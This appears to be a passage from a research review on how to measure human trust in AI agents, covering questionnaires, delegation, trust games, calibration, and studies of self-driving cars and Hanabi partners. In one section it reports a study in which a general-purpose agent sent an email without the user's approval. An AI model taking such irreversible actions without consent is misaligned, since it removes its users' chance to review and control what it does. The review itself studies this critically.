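Reliability is how consistent a measure is. For questionnaires, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items $k$ and, in its standardised form, on their average correlation $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

A long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items agree only moderately. Twelve items with an average correlation of only 0.5 give an alpha of 0.92. McGrath and colleagues report 0.94 to 0.95 for their full scale. Their three-item version asks people how confident they are in the AI assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. Its alpha is 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so the three items are nearly the same question. The short version is convenient for an experimenter who wants to ask after every attempt at the door, since twelve statements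 would interrupt too much.

A trust questionnaire is valid if it measures trust. A questionnaire can be consistent and still measure how much people like an agent instead of how much they trust it. McGrath and colleagues tested validity by having people read short stories about AI systems. In one story, average trust was 5.03 when an assistant had previously recommended a good phone plan and 3.38 when it had recommended one with poor reception. In another version, average trust was 5.09 when the assistant had ranked plans by quality and 2.83 when it had put its sponsors' plans first. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations.

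This is good evidence that the scale responds to large differences between systems. But the gaps were about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, and a change of grip would presumably have a much smaller effect. Nobody in these studies used a system or lost anything. Participants also reported their trust and their intention to follow advice on the same questionnaire, so the two answers may partly express the same opinion. McGrath and colleagues themselves call for tests with real behaviour.

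In one of their weaker results, people's general tendency to trust other people had little relation to their trust in the AI systems, while their tendency to trust machines predicted it better. This could be useful here because, if humanlike behaviour makes people treat an agent as a person, their trust in other people should predict their trust in the gripping hand better than it predicts their trust in the backhanded one.

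Newer trust scales cover more than a machine's performance. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a scale that started from 63 items, some from questionnaires about service robots and about trust between people, including emotional trust. Such items may suit chatbots, but they also make it easier for a chatbot's warm manner to raise its score without changing what people would let it do.

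In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two scales for concepts related to trust, one for how cooperative a partner seems and one for how far the person feels part of a team. They tested the scales with 409 people across a card game, conversations with a language model and a decision-support system. Both scales have a version for human partners, so an experimenter can ask the same questions about a person and an agent. A participant might find an agent cooperative without trusting its judgement, so it would be a mistake to count perceived cooperativeness as trust.

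*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about the use of generative AI, similarly distinguishes between trust, reliance and dependency. It covers a scale by Hou and colleagues that separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative ways of relying on AI while solving problems. Two people with the same trust score could differ on all four types of reliance.

### Trust to do what?

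A person trusts an agent to do something, but the questionnaire item "I can trust the system" does not name a task, so participants have to imagine one. One participant may picture the hand opening a cupboard while another pictures it holding a door for a child, and their ratings would then be about different tasks.

Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) measured both trust in specific situations and general trust in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*. They put 62 people in a driving simulator, paused the automated car just before each of nine situations, such as a crosswalk or a roundabout, and asked how sure participants were "that the vehicle can handle this situation". They measured general trust with a modified version of Jian and colleagues' scale. General trust rose from 4.13 to 4.36 over the session, although participants saw only a short motorway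 drive and the approach to each situation, never how the car dealt with it. General trust can apparently grow without much evidence of how the car handles the situations that matter.

For the robot hands, a better question might be "How sure are you that this hand will open this door within ten seconds without damaging it?" An experimenter can compare the answers with how often the hand succeeds. The answers cover only that door, though, and they leave out whether the agent is working in the person's interest, which matters a great deal for an assistant that recommends phone plans. The three-item scale has no item about integrity, so it can show that trust in the sponsored assistant fell but not why.

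### Delegating, following advice and stepping in

In a delegation task, participants choose between doing a job themselves and delegating it to the agent. Suppose they earn £1 each time the door opens, whether they steer the hand by remote control or let it act alone. The measure of trust is the share of attempts they delegate. This choice is close to the decision developers care about, but people may delegate because they are bored or bad at steering. Letting them choose between the two hands removes that problem but draws their attention to the difference in movement.

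Many agents give advice instead of acting. When the advice is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If someone guesses that a repair will take 40 minutes, the agent suggests 60, and the person revises the guess to 45, the weight is (45 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from people who all split the difference or from a group in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

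When an agent gives yes-or-no advice, researchers count how often people switch to its answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these switches by who was right. Switching from a correct answer to a wrong one counts as over-reliance, and switching from a wrong answer to a correct one counts as correct reliance. If the person and the agent agreed from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the agent.

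Asking people for a first answer may make them reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. By the paper's figures, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, but people switched in only about 29%. This low rate of switching looks like distrust, but it could also be attachment to their first answer.

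If an agent acts continuously, as a self-driving car does, an experimenter can record how often and how early people take over. This measures trust while the agent is acting, without having to ask people about it. But people may leave an agent alone because they have stopped paying attention, and a good agent gives them few reasons to step in. Humanlike behaviour also affects how easily people can judge what is happening. Someone watching the backhanded hand might intervene because they can't tell whether it is succeeding, even if they would have bet on it beforehand.

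### Staking money

A bet makes people risk something on their opinion. The experimenter could give each participant £10 and let them stake any part of it on the hand. They would double their stake if the hand opened the door and lose it otherwise. However, cautious people will stake less than others who trust the hand equally. To reduce this problem, the experimenter could instead offer a choice between £10 if the hand opens the door and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning £10. If someone prefers the hand to a ticket with an 80% chance, but prefers a ticket with a 90% chance to the hand, they presumably think the hand has between an 80% and 90% chance of opening the door. The prize is the same either way, so a general dislike of risk should matter much less.

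Economists more often use the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. In a simple version, the first player receives an amount $E$ and sends any part of it, $x$, to the second player. The experimenter triples that amount. The second player then returns any amount $y$, from nothing to $3x$. The payoffs are:

- **First player:** $E - x + y$
- **Second player:** $3x - y$

If the first player starts with £10 and sends all of it, the second player receives £30. Returning half leaves both with £15, and returning nothing leaves the first player with £0. A second player who cares only about money would return nothing, and a first player who expects this would send nothing.

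In the trust game, the money triples automatically, so the first player only has to predict how much the second will give back. The game therefore measures expected fairness more than expected competence. A person could expect a chatbot to split the money evenly and still doubt its directions to the station. The first player's generosity also affects the amount sent, and participants may wonder who keeps the money that a chatbot doesn't return. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) let people entrust 0 to 100 points to a chatbot. A more humanlike design made almost no difference to the number of points, but it may still have changed people's trust in the chatbot's abilities.

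The experimenter could adapt the game slightly to suit the robot hands by tripling the money only if the hand opens the door, and always returning half of the resulting amount to the participant, so that fairness no longer plays any part. A participant who sends $x$ then receives $1.5x$ if the hand succeeds and $0.5x$ if it fails, so sending money is profitable on average only if the hand's chance of success is above one half.

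### Heart rate and skin conductance

Physiological measures can be recorded throughout an experiment without asking the participant questions. Electrodes on the fingers measure skin conductance, which is how easily a tiny current passes through the skin. Sweat increases conductance, and the sweat glands respond within a few seconds when something startles or excites a person. Heart rate also rises with alarm, but it depends on breathing, movement and effort too. In a driving simulator, for example, an experimenter could stage a near miss and compare how strongly passengers react when the driver is humanlike and when it is mechanical.

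These signals show arousal, which is not a reliable measure of trust. People's hearts can race on a roller coaster that they trust completely. A calm passenger might trust the driver or might not have noticed the danger, and someone watching an incompetent agent may be calm because nothing is at stake. The problem is worse with humanlike agents, because eeriness could raise arousal on its own, and so could the speed of a backhanded movement.

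Physiological measures are most useful for showing when a person reacts. If skin conductance jumps just as the hand reaches for the handle, the experimenter knows to ask about that moment. Resting levels vary a lot between people, so comparing each person's readings with their own resting level is more informative than comparing them with other people's readings.

### When people's answers and actions disagree

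Alipour and colleagues' review of the uncanny valley and trust found that most of its 53 studies relied on subjective measures of trust. Such measures can mislead when people's answers don't predict their actions. In Kulms and Kopp's experiment, a more human appearance raised the trust people reported but not the trust they showed in their actions, so a questionnaire alone would have seemed to support humanlike design.

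Some of the disagreement comes from measurement error. If a questionnaire has reliability $R_x$ and a behavioural measure has reliability $R_y$, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

A single decision to delegate is a noisy measure of reliance, with a reliability of perhaps 0.4. Its correlation with a trust questionnaire whose reliability is 0.9 would be only 0.6, even if trust completely determined reliance. Measuring repeated decisions would reduce the noise.

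The rest of the disagreement may be real. Scharowski and colleagues argue that since trust is an attitude, studies that record only reliance don't measure trust. One could reply that if trust means being willing to risk a loss, ratings don't measure it either, because people risk nothing by giving them. An experiment on humanlike behaviour needs to measure both ratings and reliance, and the ratings should be about the same task that people then make a decision on. Otherwise a general opinion about robots may fail to predict a choice about one door, and that failure wouldn't show whether people act on their trust.

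### How stakes and reversibility change the answer

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, show how much the task can matter. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting it to ask first |
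|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who had told it to send the email and still expected a chance to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the person accepts that the agent did the job well enough but regrets that it acted without approval. They conclude that students decide how much to trust the agent task by task, and that irreversible actions which other people can see reduce trust more than high stakes do. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but students trusted the agent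 with it nearly as much as with finding a deadline.

The study can't show which feature of the email mattered. The email was irreversible, visible to a professor and socially awkward, and students also thought the agent handled it less well, which is reason enough to trust it less. Pochampally and colleagues classify the assignment check as irreversible too, although the agent only identified the right file and the student could still look before submitting anything. Trust in the other four tasks varied by 0.15 points, so most of the evidence that trust depends on the task comes from the email. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that separating these causes would take an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently while holding the stakes constant.

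These are also ratings, since the researchers required everyone to use the agent. A follow-up could let people choose between doing the task themselves, approving each step, and letting the agent work alone. Approval is a useful middle option because the students' trust in the agent to write an email clearly differed from their trust in it to send one. When they compared OpenClaw with ordinary chatbots, 14 of the 20 called it more capable and 18 called it riskier.

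People who prefer the gripping robot hand for a cupboard door may not prefer it for a front door that locks behind them. When a mistake has serious consequences, the effect of the grip could disappear because people give more weight to the success rate, or it could grow because they want a hand whose next move they can predict. An experimenter would have to test both kinds of door.

### Measuring calibration

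A trust score measures how much people trust an agent, but to find out whether that trust is deserved, an experimenter has to compare it with what the agent can do. Walker and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with those of three engineers who were developing the car. The participants rated the car lower than the engineers did in three situations and higher in two. In the remaining four, the difference wasn't significant. Walker and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, but only an equivalence test could support that. The engineers could also have been wrong, because they were estimating how a finished version of the car would behave.

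With decisions instead of ratings, signal detection theory offers a cleaner measure. The experimenter needs to know beforehand where the agent will succeed and where it will fail. A hit is relying on the agent when it will succeed, and a false alarm is relying on it when it will fail. The hit rate is the share of the agent's successes on which the person relied, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for its failures. The measure of calibration is

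$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who relies equally often in both kinds of case has a $d'$ of 0, however much or little they trust the agent. The overall level of trust is a separate quantity, the criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\right]$$

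A low $c$ means the person relies on the agent readily. In the disagreements that Berger and colleagues analysed, the hit rate was 34% and the false alarm rate was 20%, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6. People were reluctant to follow the AI and poor at telling its good advice from its bad.

A familiar grip could change either $c$ or $d'$. If it makes people readier to rely on the hand everywhere, with jammed locks as well as ordinary handles, hits and false alarms both rise. Then $c$ falls while $d'$ may not change, in which case people trust the hand more but are no better at judging when to rely on it. If the grip helps people see when the hand is about to fail, $d'$ rises, and that would be a much better argument for humanlike behaviour.

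When a participant makes only a few decisions, a rate of 0% or 100% is likely, which makes $z$ infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses $d'$ to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. It avoids infinite values by adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases, so five hits out of five become 5.5/6, or 92%.

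A low $d'$ isn't always the person's fault. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition under which people must tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, so following a very accurate system every time counts only as compliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises the usual definition for lacking a formal statistical basis, and it separates how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell the cases apart. The second approach seems fairer, because if the hand opens 95% of doors and nothing distinguishes the other 5% in advance, always relying on it may be the best anyone can do, even though $d'$ is 0.

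An experiment on calibration therefore needs doors that differ visibly and enough failures to analyse. The experimenter should first test each hand many times on every door, because the gripping hand might fail at a lock that the backhanded one can open. Relying on the hand at that door would then be a false alarm for the gripping-hand group and a hit for the other group.

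## Results with self-driving cars and robots

Passengers in a self-driving car depend on an agent they can't easily control, and a mistake could injure them. That makes cars a better test of trust than video clips of a robot hand, although most experiments take place in simulators or on closed courses. Researchers have tried all three treatments on passengers: adding humanlike cues, making the driving more humanlike, and telling them a human is driving.

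### A car with a name and a voice

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, tested humanlike cues with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and another had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The third group had the same autonomous car with a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice. Everyone drove two courses and answered questions about trust after the first. About six minutes into the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit their car. The researchers made the crash almost unavoidable so that everyone would have the same experience, and only one person, in the ordinary car, avoided it.

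The voice could have seriously confounded the results, because a car that announces what it is about to do gives people a reason to trust it whether or not it seems human. Waytz and colleagues mostly avoided this problem. In the plain autonomous car, an experimenter followed a script that described the car's features, suggested when to use them and explained what was about to happen. The recordings for Iris followed the same script, "modified where necessary", so the two groups probably heard much the same information. Differences in wording or timing could still matter, and because the name, gender and voice were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them had an effect.

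| Measure | Ordinary car | Autonomous car | Autonomous car with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

All the scores except those in the first row are standardised, so 0 is about the average for all participants.

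Waytz and colleagues conclude that people's answers, behaviour and bodily reactions all showed more trust as the car gained humanlike features. But self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the autonomous cars with and without those features (p = 0.14). The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. With roughly 33 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the features may have had no effect on reported trust or quite a large one.

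The evidence for the cues therefore comes mainly from the crash. The calmness score combined the rise in a person's heart rate over the next 20 seconds with student raters' judgments of how startled the person looked on video. People in the car with cues were calmer than those in the plain autonomous car by about 0.7 standard deviations (p = 0.001). Waytz and colleagues reason that someone who trusts a car will stay relaxed in an alarming situation. That's plausible, but a friendly voice might also soothe people without convincing them that the car drives well. The score is also noisy, because heart rate and startle correlated at only 0.28, giving a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.44. Waytz and colleagues report only the combined score, so it isn't clear whether heart rate alone differed between the cars.

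The overall trust score, which did differ significantly (p = 0.02), averages eight questionnaire items and the two crash measures. The crash measures make up only a fifth of the score, but a calculation from the means attributes to them nearly half of the gap between the autonomous cars. Whether this experiment shows that cues raise trust depends a lot on whether staying calm in a crash counts as trust.

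The manipulation check also has a problem. To measure how humanlike the car's mind seemed, Waytz and colleagues asked how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen, and plan a route. An engineer could rate a car highly on all four without thinking it had a mind. These questions come close to measuring whether the car seems competent, so they overlap with the trust questionnaire, which covered whether it would drive safely.

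This matters for the paper's mediation analysis, which tested statistically whether perceived human-likeness explains the car's effect on trust. The analysis supported that explanation, but answers to the two sets of questions may partly reflect the same opinion. The analysis also included the ordinary car, and about 70% of the total rise in perceived mind came between that car and a self-driving car with no name or voice.

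After the crash, people blamed the car with humanlike cues and its makers less than they blamed the plain autonomous car and its makers (p = 0.03). The lower blame was fair, since the other driver had caused the crash. But the car never made a mistake in the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether a pleasant voice would also reduce blame for a crash that the car did cause. If it did, the manufacturer would benefit, but people's trust would match the car's reliability less well. Adding a second crash, in which the car runs a red light, would be an easy way to test this.

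None of these results is about reliance. The closest measure was the share of time people looked away from the road, which was 2.8% in the plain autonomous car and 2.7% in the one with cues. People in both groups looked away so little that a difference would have been hard to detect.

### A pod that peeks round corners

In *Driving Style*, Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019) instead changed how the vehicles drove. They invited 43 employees of a car manufacturer to ride in small driverless pods around a warehouse built to resemble a town centre. Two-metre partitions often hid one pod from the other at junctions. Passengers rode alone, without a steering wheel or pedals, and their only control was an emergency stop button.

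For 22 passengers, the pods drove in a humanlike way, slowing at each junction and creeping forward as if checking that it was safe. For the other 21, the pods drove as if they already knew where the other pod was, going straight through when the way was clear and otherwise stopping for a pod that the passenger couldn't yet see. Both styles followed a fixed programme.

After each of four rides, passengers filled in Jian and colleagues' 12-item trust scale, on which the total can range from 12 to 84:

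| Ride | Humanlike driving | Machine-like driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.30 | 63.19 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 59.55 | 66.33 | 6.78 |
| 3 | 65.85 | 68.29 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 67.20 | 69.38 | 2.18 |

Humanlike driving scored lower than machine-like driving every time, by an average of 3.8 points, but the difference was not significant (F(1,39) = 1.71, p = 0.20, with 41 passengers in the analysis). Oliveira and colleagues report an observed power of 25%, but that figure follows directly from the difference they found, so it gives no information beyond the p-value. A confidence interval calculated from their results is more useful. It runs from about 2 points in favour of humanlike driving to about 10 points in favour of machine-like driving.

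The experiment can't rule out that humanlike driving lowers trust considerably. It is better evidence against a large benefit, because 2 points is only about a fifth of the standard deviation between passengers. However, the study was so small that the true difference would have had to be about 8 points for it to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The gap on the second ride would be significant by itself (p ≈ 0.03), but not after correcting for multiple comparisons across the four rides. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the humanlike driving may have seemed awkward and that passengers needed a couple of rides to make sense of it. According to a University of Warwick press release about the experiment, *Do passengers prefer autonomous vehicles driven like machines or like humans?* (2019), the gap narrowed over the four rides, though it widened on the second ride before narrowing.

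Trust rose by 7 points between the first and last rides, almost twice the average gap between the styles. A few uneventful rides seem to have affected trust more than how the pod approached corners. Humanlike driving showed no advantage even though the scale includes the item about familiarity, which should favour a familiar way of driving.

The passengers' comments suggest why the humanlike driving might not have helped. Some in the humanlike pods reasoned in line with the prediction argument. One compared the pod to a person who can't see round a corner and edges out for a better view. Another thought that driving like a human could only inspire confidence, because "that's what we're used to". But a third expected a pod with sensors on all sides to detect immediately whether the way was clear, without edging out. A fourth found it strange for a machine to behave like a human driver at all.

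Reactions to the machine-like pods were also mixed. One passenger concluded that the pod had stopped because it knew something was coming. Another knew the corner was clear but still felt uneasy when the pod took it without checking, because on a real road something might have been there.

People creep out of junctions because they can't see round corners. A pod that does the same may share that limitation or may be copying a habit it doesn't need, and neither is a good reason to trust it. The gripping hand is different, because a firm hold on the handle helps a machine control a heavy door just as it helps a person. Perhaps humanlike behaviour raises trust only when a person's reason for the behaviour also applies to the machine. An experimenter could test this by telling half the passengers that the pods share their positions by radio. Those passengers should then think creeping forward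 is pointless, while the rest should still think it is careful.

Several features of the experiment make its results less certain. Oliveira and colleagues ran the two groups about a week apart, so they didn't fully randomise people between the styles. Passengers complained about sharp turns, especially in the machine-like pods, which may have hidden a larger preference for that style. Ten passengers suspected that the pods were following a fixed route. The interviews asked people to explain the pod's behaviour, but nobody rated how humanlike it was. Without a proper manipulation check, it is hard to say how much of the null result comes from passengers who never noticed the intended difference.

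### Is a comfortable passenger a trusting one?

A later simulator study, *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022), seems to give the opposite result. In it, 24 people rode along the same five miles of simulated road with three automated driving styles. Two were replays of real people's drives, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a neural network called Turner. On separate days, participants rated how comfortable and how natural each style was, from −5 to +5. The researchers told them that a natural style was the one "closest to your own driving".

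Both human recordings scored higher than Turner for naturalness. In ratings of the whole drive, only the defensive recording scored higher than Turner for comfort. The aggressive recording and Turner didn't differ significantly in comfort (p = 0.49), although the paper's abstract describes both recordings as more comfortable than Turner. In shorter ratings that people gave during the drive, the odds of a higher comfort rating were 7.2 times as great for the defensive recording as for Turner, and 1.8 times as great for the aggressive recording.

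Human-likeness can't explain the difference between the two recordings, because people produced both, but smoothness probably can. The defensive drive had fewer and gentler changes of speed than Turner's, while the aggressive one was faster. The researchers had trained Turner to imitate ten people, so it wasn't really an alternative to humanlike driving either. They acknowledge that the small amount of data and the simple software that turned its plans into steering and speed limited how well it drove. The experiment therefore compared good human driving with a flawed copy of it, whereas Oliveira and colleagues compared two styles that each made sense.

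Naturalness and comfort also differed among the 11 participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking intense and risky experiences. They found the aggressive drive about as natural as the defensive one, but much less comfortable. Evidently some people recognise their own way of driving in a car but don't want to be driven that way. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hartwich and others (2018) in which younger drivers preferred a replay of their own driving, but drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster and less familiar driving.

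Comfort overlaps with trust, since someone who expects a crash is unlikely to relax, and Peng and colleagues cite studies in which the two are associated. But a tight turn can be uncomfortable even when it is safe, and a car that gives a comfortable ride may still fail to detect a pedestrian. Waytz and colleagues counted comfort as part of liking, and liking hardly differed between their two autonomous cars (p = 0.55), although the crash measures did. The ratings in the Leeds simulator are therefore weak evidence of whether people would let any of the three systems drive them to work.

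Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with the pods. One is that comfort and naturalness are different concepts from trust. The other is that the pods moved slowly in a warehouse, while the simulated roads had speed limits of up to 60 miles per hour. Smoothness presumably matters more when a vehicle takes bends at higher speeds.

The timing of questions about trust could also matter. In *Exploring automated vehicle driving styles as a source of trust information*, Ekman and Johansson collected passengers' reactions during test runs, directly after each run and in a final interview. Passengers expressed trust through feelings and comparisons during the runs, but reasoned about the vehicle more analytically directly afterwards. The final interviews gave more mixed results. A comfort rating given during a ride may therefore reflect feelings and comparisons more than a questionnaire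 completed just after it.

Peng and colleagues also cite work by Price and others (2016), in which people judged an automated car that kept precisely to the centre of its lane to be more competent than cars that drifted more. Human drivers also drift, so copying that habit to make a car seem natural could make it seem less capable, the opposite of what we would expect if humanlike behaviour increased trust.

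### The same driving under a different name

Changing only who passengers think is driving avoids all these differences in driving. *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective* (2019) describes a simulator experiment in which software always drove, but passengers believed either that a person was driving or that the car was driving itself. An experimenter sat in the driver's seat and either pretended to steer or kept his hands off the wheel.

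The 24 students who took part each had four rides on a simulated German motorway. The researchers also changed how the car overtook. In the defensive style it began to pull out 150 metres behind the vehicle in front, and in the sporty style it waited until the gap was 80 metres. The average trust ratings were:

| Driving style | "A human is driving" | "The car is driving" |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 5.69 | 4.75 |
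| Sporty | 4.18 | 4.05 |

People trusted the car more when its driver was labelled as human, even though the car moved in the same way. The label made a difference of 0.94 points when the driving was defensive, but only 0.13 when it was sporty. On average, driving style mattered about twice as much as the label. Passengers gave a higher average rating to a car that kept its distance under the machine label than to one that didn't under the human label.

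This pattern may arise because people credit a human driver with good judgement for a cautious manoeuvre, but see a cautious machine as merely following its settings. When the driving is risky, there is less good judgement to credit. The experiment can't confirm this explanation. It also did more than describe the driver as human, since passengers saw a man with his hands on the wheel, who would have been in the same danger as them on a real road.

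Afterwards, 15 of the 24 participants said they would prefer a human driver in future, nine had no preference, and none preferred the automation. Six had noticed that the human and automated rides were similar. Keeping them in the analysis probably made the label's effect look smaller, if it changed the result at all.

These results show that people can be suspicious of a machine because it is a machine, but not that the machine can overcome the suspicion by driving like a person. Passengers who are told "the car is driving" know it is a machine, even if it overtakes as a person would. To test whether humanlike driving helps, an experimenter could add a third style of driving that independent judges had rated as mechanical but equally safe. If humanlike driving reduces the suspicion, the gap between the two columns should be smaller for humanlike driving than for mechanical driving.

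The same research project also put passengers in a real autonomous car on public roads, and tracked their eyes both there and in the simulator. A passenger who keeps checking the road and the steering wheel is, in a sense, relying less on the driver. On real roads, passengers checked such places more when the car drove itself than when a human drove. In the simulator, the label affected trust ratings more clearly than gaze, and driving style affected trust but not gaze. Trust ratings and gaze were only weakly correlated, so designers could easily reach different conclusions depending on which measure they used.

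The result from the real car is tentative because only 11 people took part. The automation also drove more slowly than the human did, so the difference in gaze might come from the driving, from the passengers' knowledge that a computer was in control, or from both. Still, people may be less willing to look away when a mistake could hurt them, and a simulator can't test that.

### What changes when the machine is a robot

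A robot's body, as well as its movement, can make it seem human. Waytz and colleagues criticise earlier experiments that changed a robot's appearance without checking whether people then attributed a mind to it. If a new face had no effect on trust in such an experiment, the reason may be that it didn't make the robot seem more human.

In *Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues showed people animations of a self-driving car in an accident, and varied both the car's style of conversation and whether a humanoid robot was present. The experiment can separate the effect of a voice from that of a body, which the one with the car called Iris could not. Their power calculations for this design called for 300 participants, three times as many as in the experiment by Waytz and colleagues, and they had tested 147 when they described the experiment.

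The driving experiments contain some hints that movement could have an uncanny valley, the proposed drop in affinity for things that are almost human. Participants found Turner, an imperfect imitation of people, the least natural of the three styles. The pods that peeked round corners may have seemed awkward to passengers before they got used to them.

Ordinary clumsiness could also explain these results. A car that changes speed jerkily is unpleasant even if nobody thinks of it as nearly human. Neither experiment measured eeriness or tested enough levels of human-likeness to find an uncanny valley. A better test would start with a smooth but plainly mechanical drive and move towards a recording of human driving in at least five steps, keeping the largest acceleration and the distance to other vehicles the same throughout. If trust dipped just before the human end, and eeriness rose at the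 same point, clumsiness would be a much weaker explanation.

A similar series of robot hands would be harder to build, because longer segments of human movement made Guo and colleagues' agents both more successful and more humanlike. An experimenter would have to train many hands and show people only the ones that opened the door about equally well.

A robot also differs from a car in who needs to predict it. A passenger in a pod can only press the emergency button, so knowing what the pod will do next is reassuring but not very useful. Someone who walks in front of the pod has to decide whether to keep going. Oliveira and colleagues cite Dey and Terken, who observed hundreds of encounters between pedestrians and ordinary vehicles and found that people seldom used explicit signals and relied more on how the vehicle moved. Creeping up to a corner could therefore help pedestrians even if the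 passenger finds it pointless.

The same could be true of the robot hand. A person who only sends it to open a door may care mostly about whether the door opens. A person standing beside it needs to know when it will pull and where the door will swing, and a familiar grip might help them predict that. The experiments on passengers barely address this possibility. An experimenter could test it by stopping each hand partway through the movement, asking people what it will do next, and then measuring how close they are willing to stand.

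## Results with game-playing partners

A player in a cooperative game has more need to predict the agent than a passenger in a self-driving car does, because a good move depends on what the partner will do next. The partners are often learned agents, and the computer records every move, so an experimenter can compare what people thought of an agent with what it did. But the stakes are lower than in a car, because a player with a bad partner can lose only points and perhaps a few dollars.

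Much of this research uses Hanabi, a card game in which the players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game, and the highest possible score is 25. Players can't talk, so they have to work out why their partner chose a particular hint.

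Developers often train Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The copies can settle on a private code in which, for example, a hint about red means "discard your oldest card". This works well between copies but is useless to a person who takes the hint literally.

### Do people prefer a partner that follows human conventions?

Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, writes that people regarded rule-based Hanabi agents as better teammates, even though learned agents had begun to score slightly higher with human players. He cites a 2021 experiment by Ho Chit Siu and others that compared two agents, SmartBot and Other-Play. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote, including common human conventions. Other-Play is a learned agent whose training discourages arbitrary codes,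 such as ones that treat red differently from blue. The preference for SmartBot fits the claim that people trust agents that act like people, but the two agents were built so differently that other differences between them could also explain it.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the same group, included both agents again. Participants rated them similarly, so the preference may be weaker than it first seemed.

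The 241 participants in the larger study each played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight. The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants knew their partners only as the "first bot" and the "second bot". They received $5, plus $1 for every point of their average score. After playing with each agent, they rated eight statements, including "I trust the bot to do the right thing" and "The bot is predictable". At the end they also said which bot they had trusted more and which was more predictable.

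Siu and colleagues don't report the answers about trust separately. They combine the answers to six statements into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35, which also covers understanding the bot's intentions and expecting to do well in a future game. The study is therefore evidence of how much people liked a partner overall, but it can't show whether predictable agents earned more trust, because the rating includes both trust and predictability.

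An agent that moved at random received the lowest ratings, and three agents trained by a method called off-belief learning were among the highest rated. Other-Play and a similar learned agent, Any-Play, received low ratings although they had the highest scores of any agent when paired with unfamiliar agents, so working well with many other machines apparently didn't make them good partners for people.

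### What went with a high rating

Before the experiment, Siu and colleagues had the agents play many games with one another and measured how each behaved. They then correlated these measurements, and the scores that people achieved with the agents, with the teamwork ratings. These are some of the results without the random agent, which was so bad that it distorted several of them:

| Property | Correlation with teamwork rating |
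|---|---|
| Coordination from one move to the next (curved relation) | 0.33 |
| Variety of moves | 0.30 |
| Score with agents trained by the same method | 0.23 |
| Score with the human participant | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of agent | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Discarding a card it should know is playable | −0.20 |

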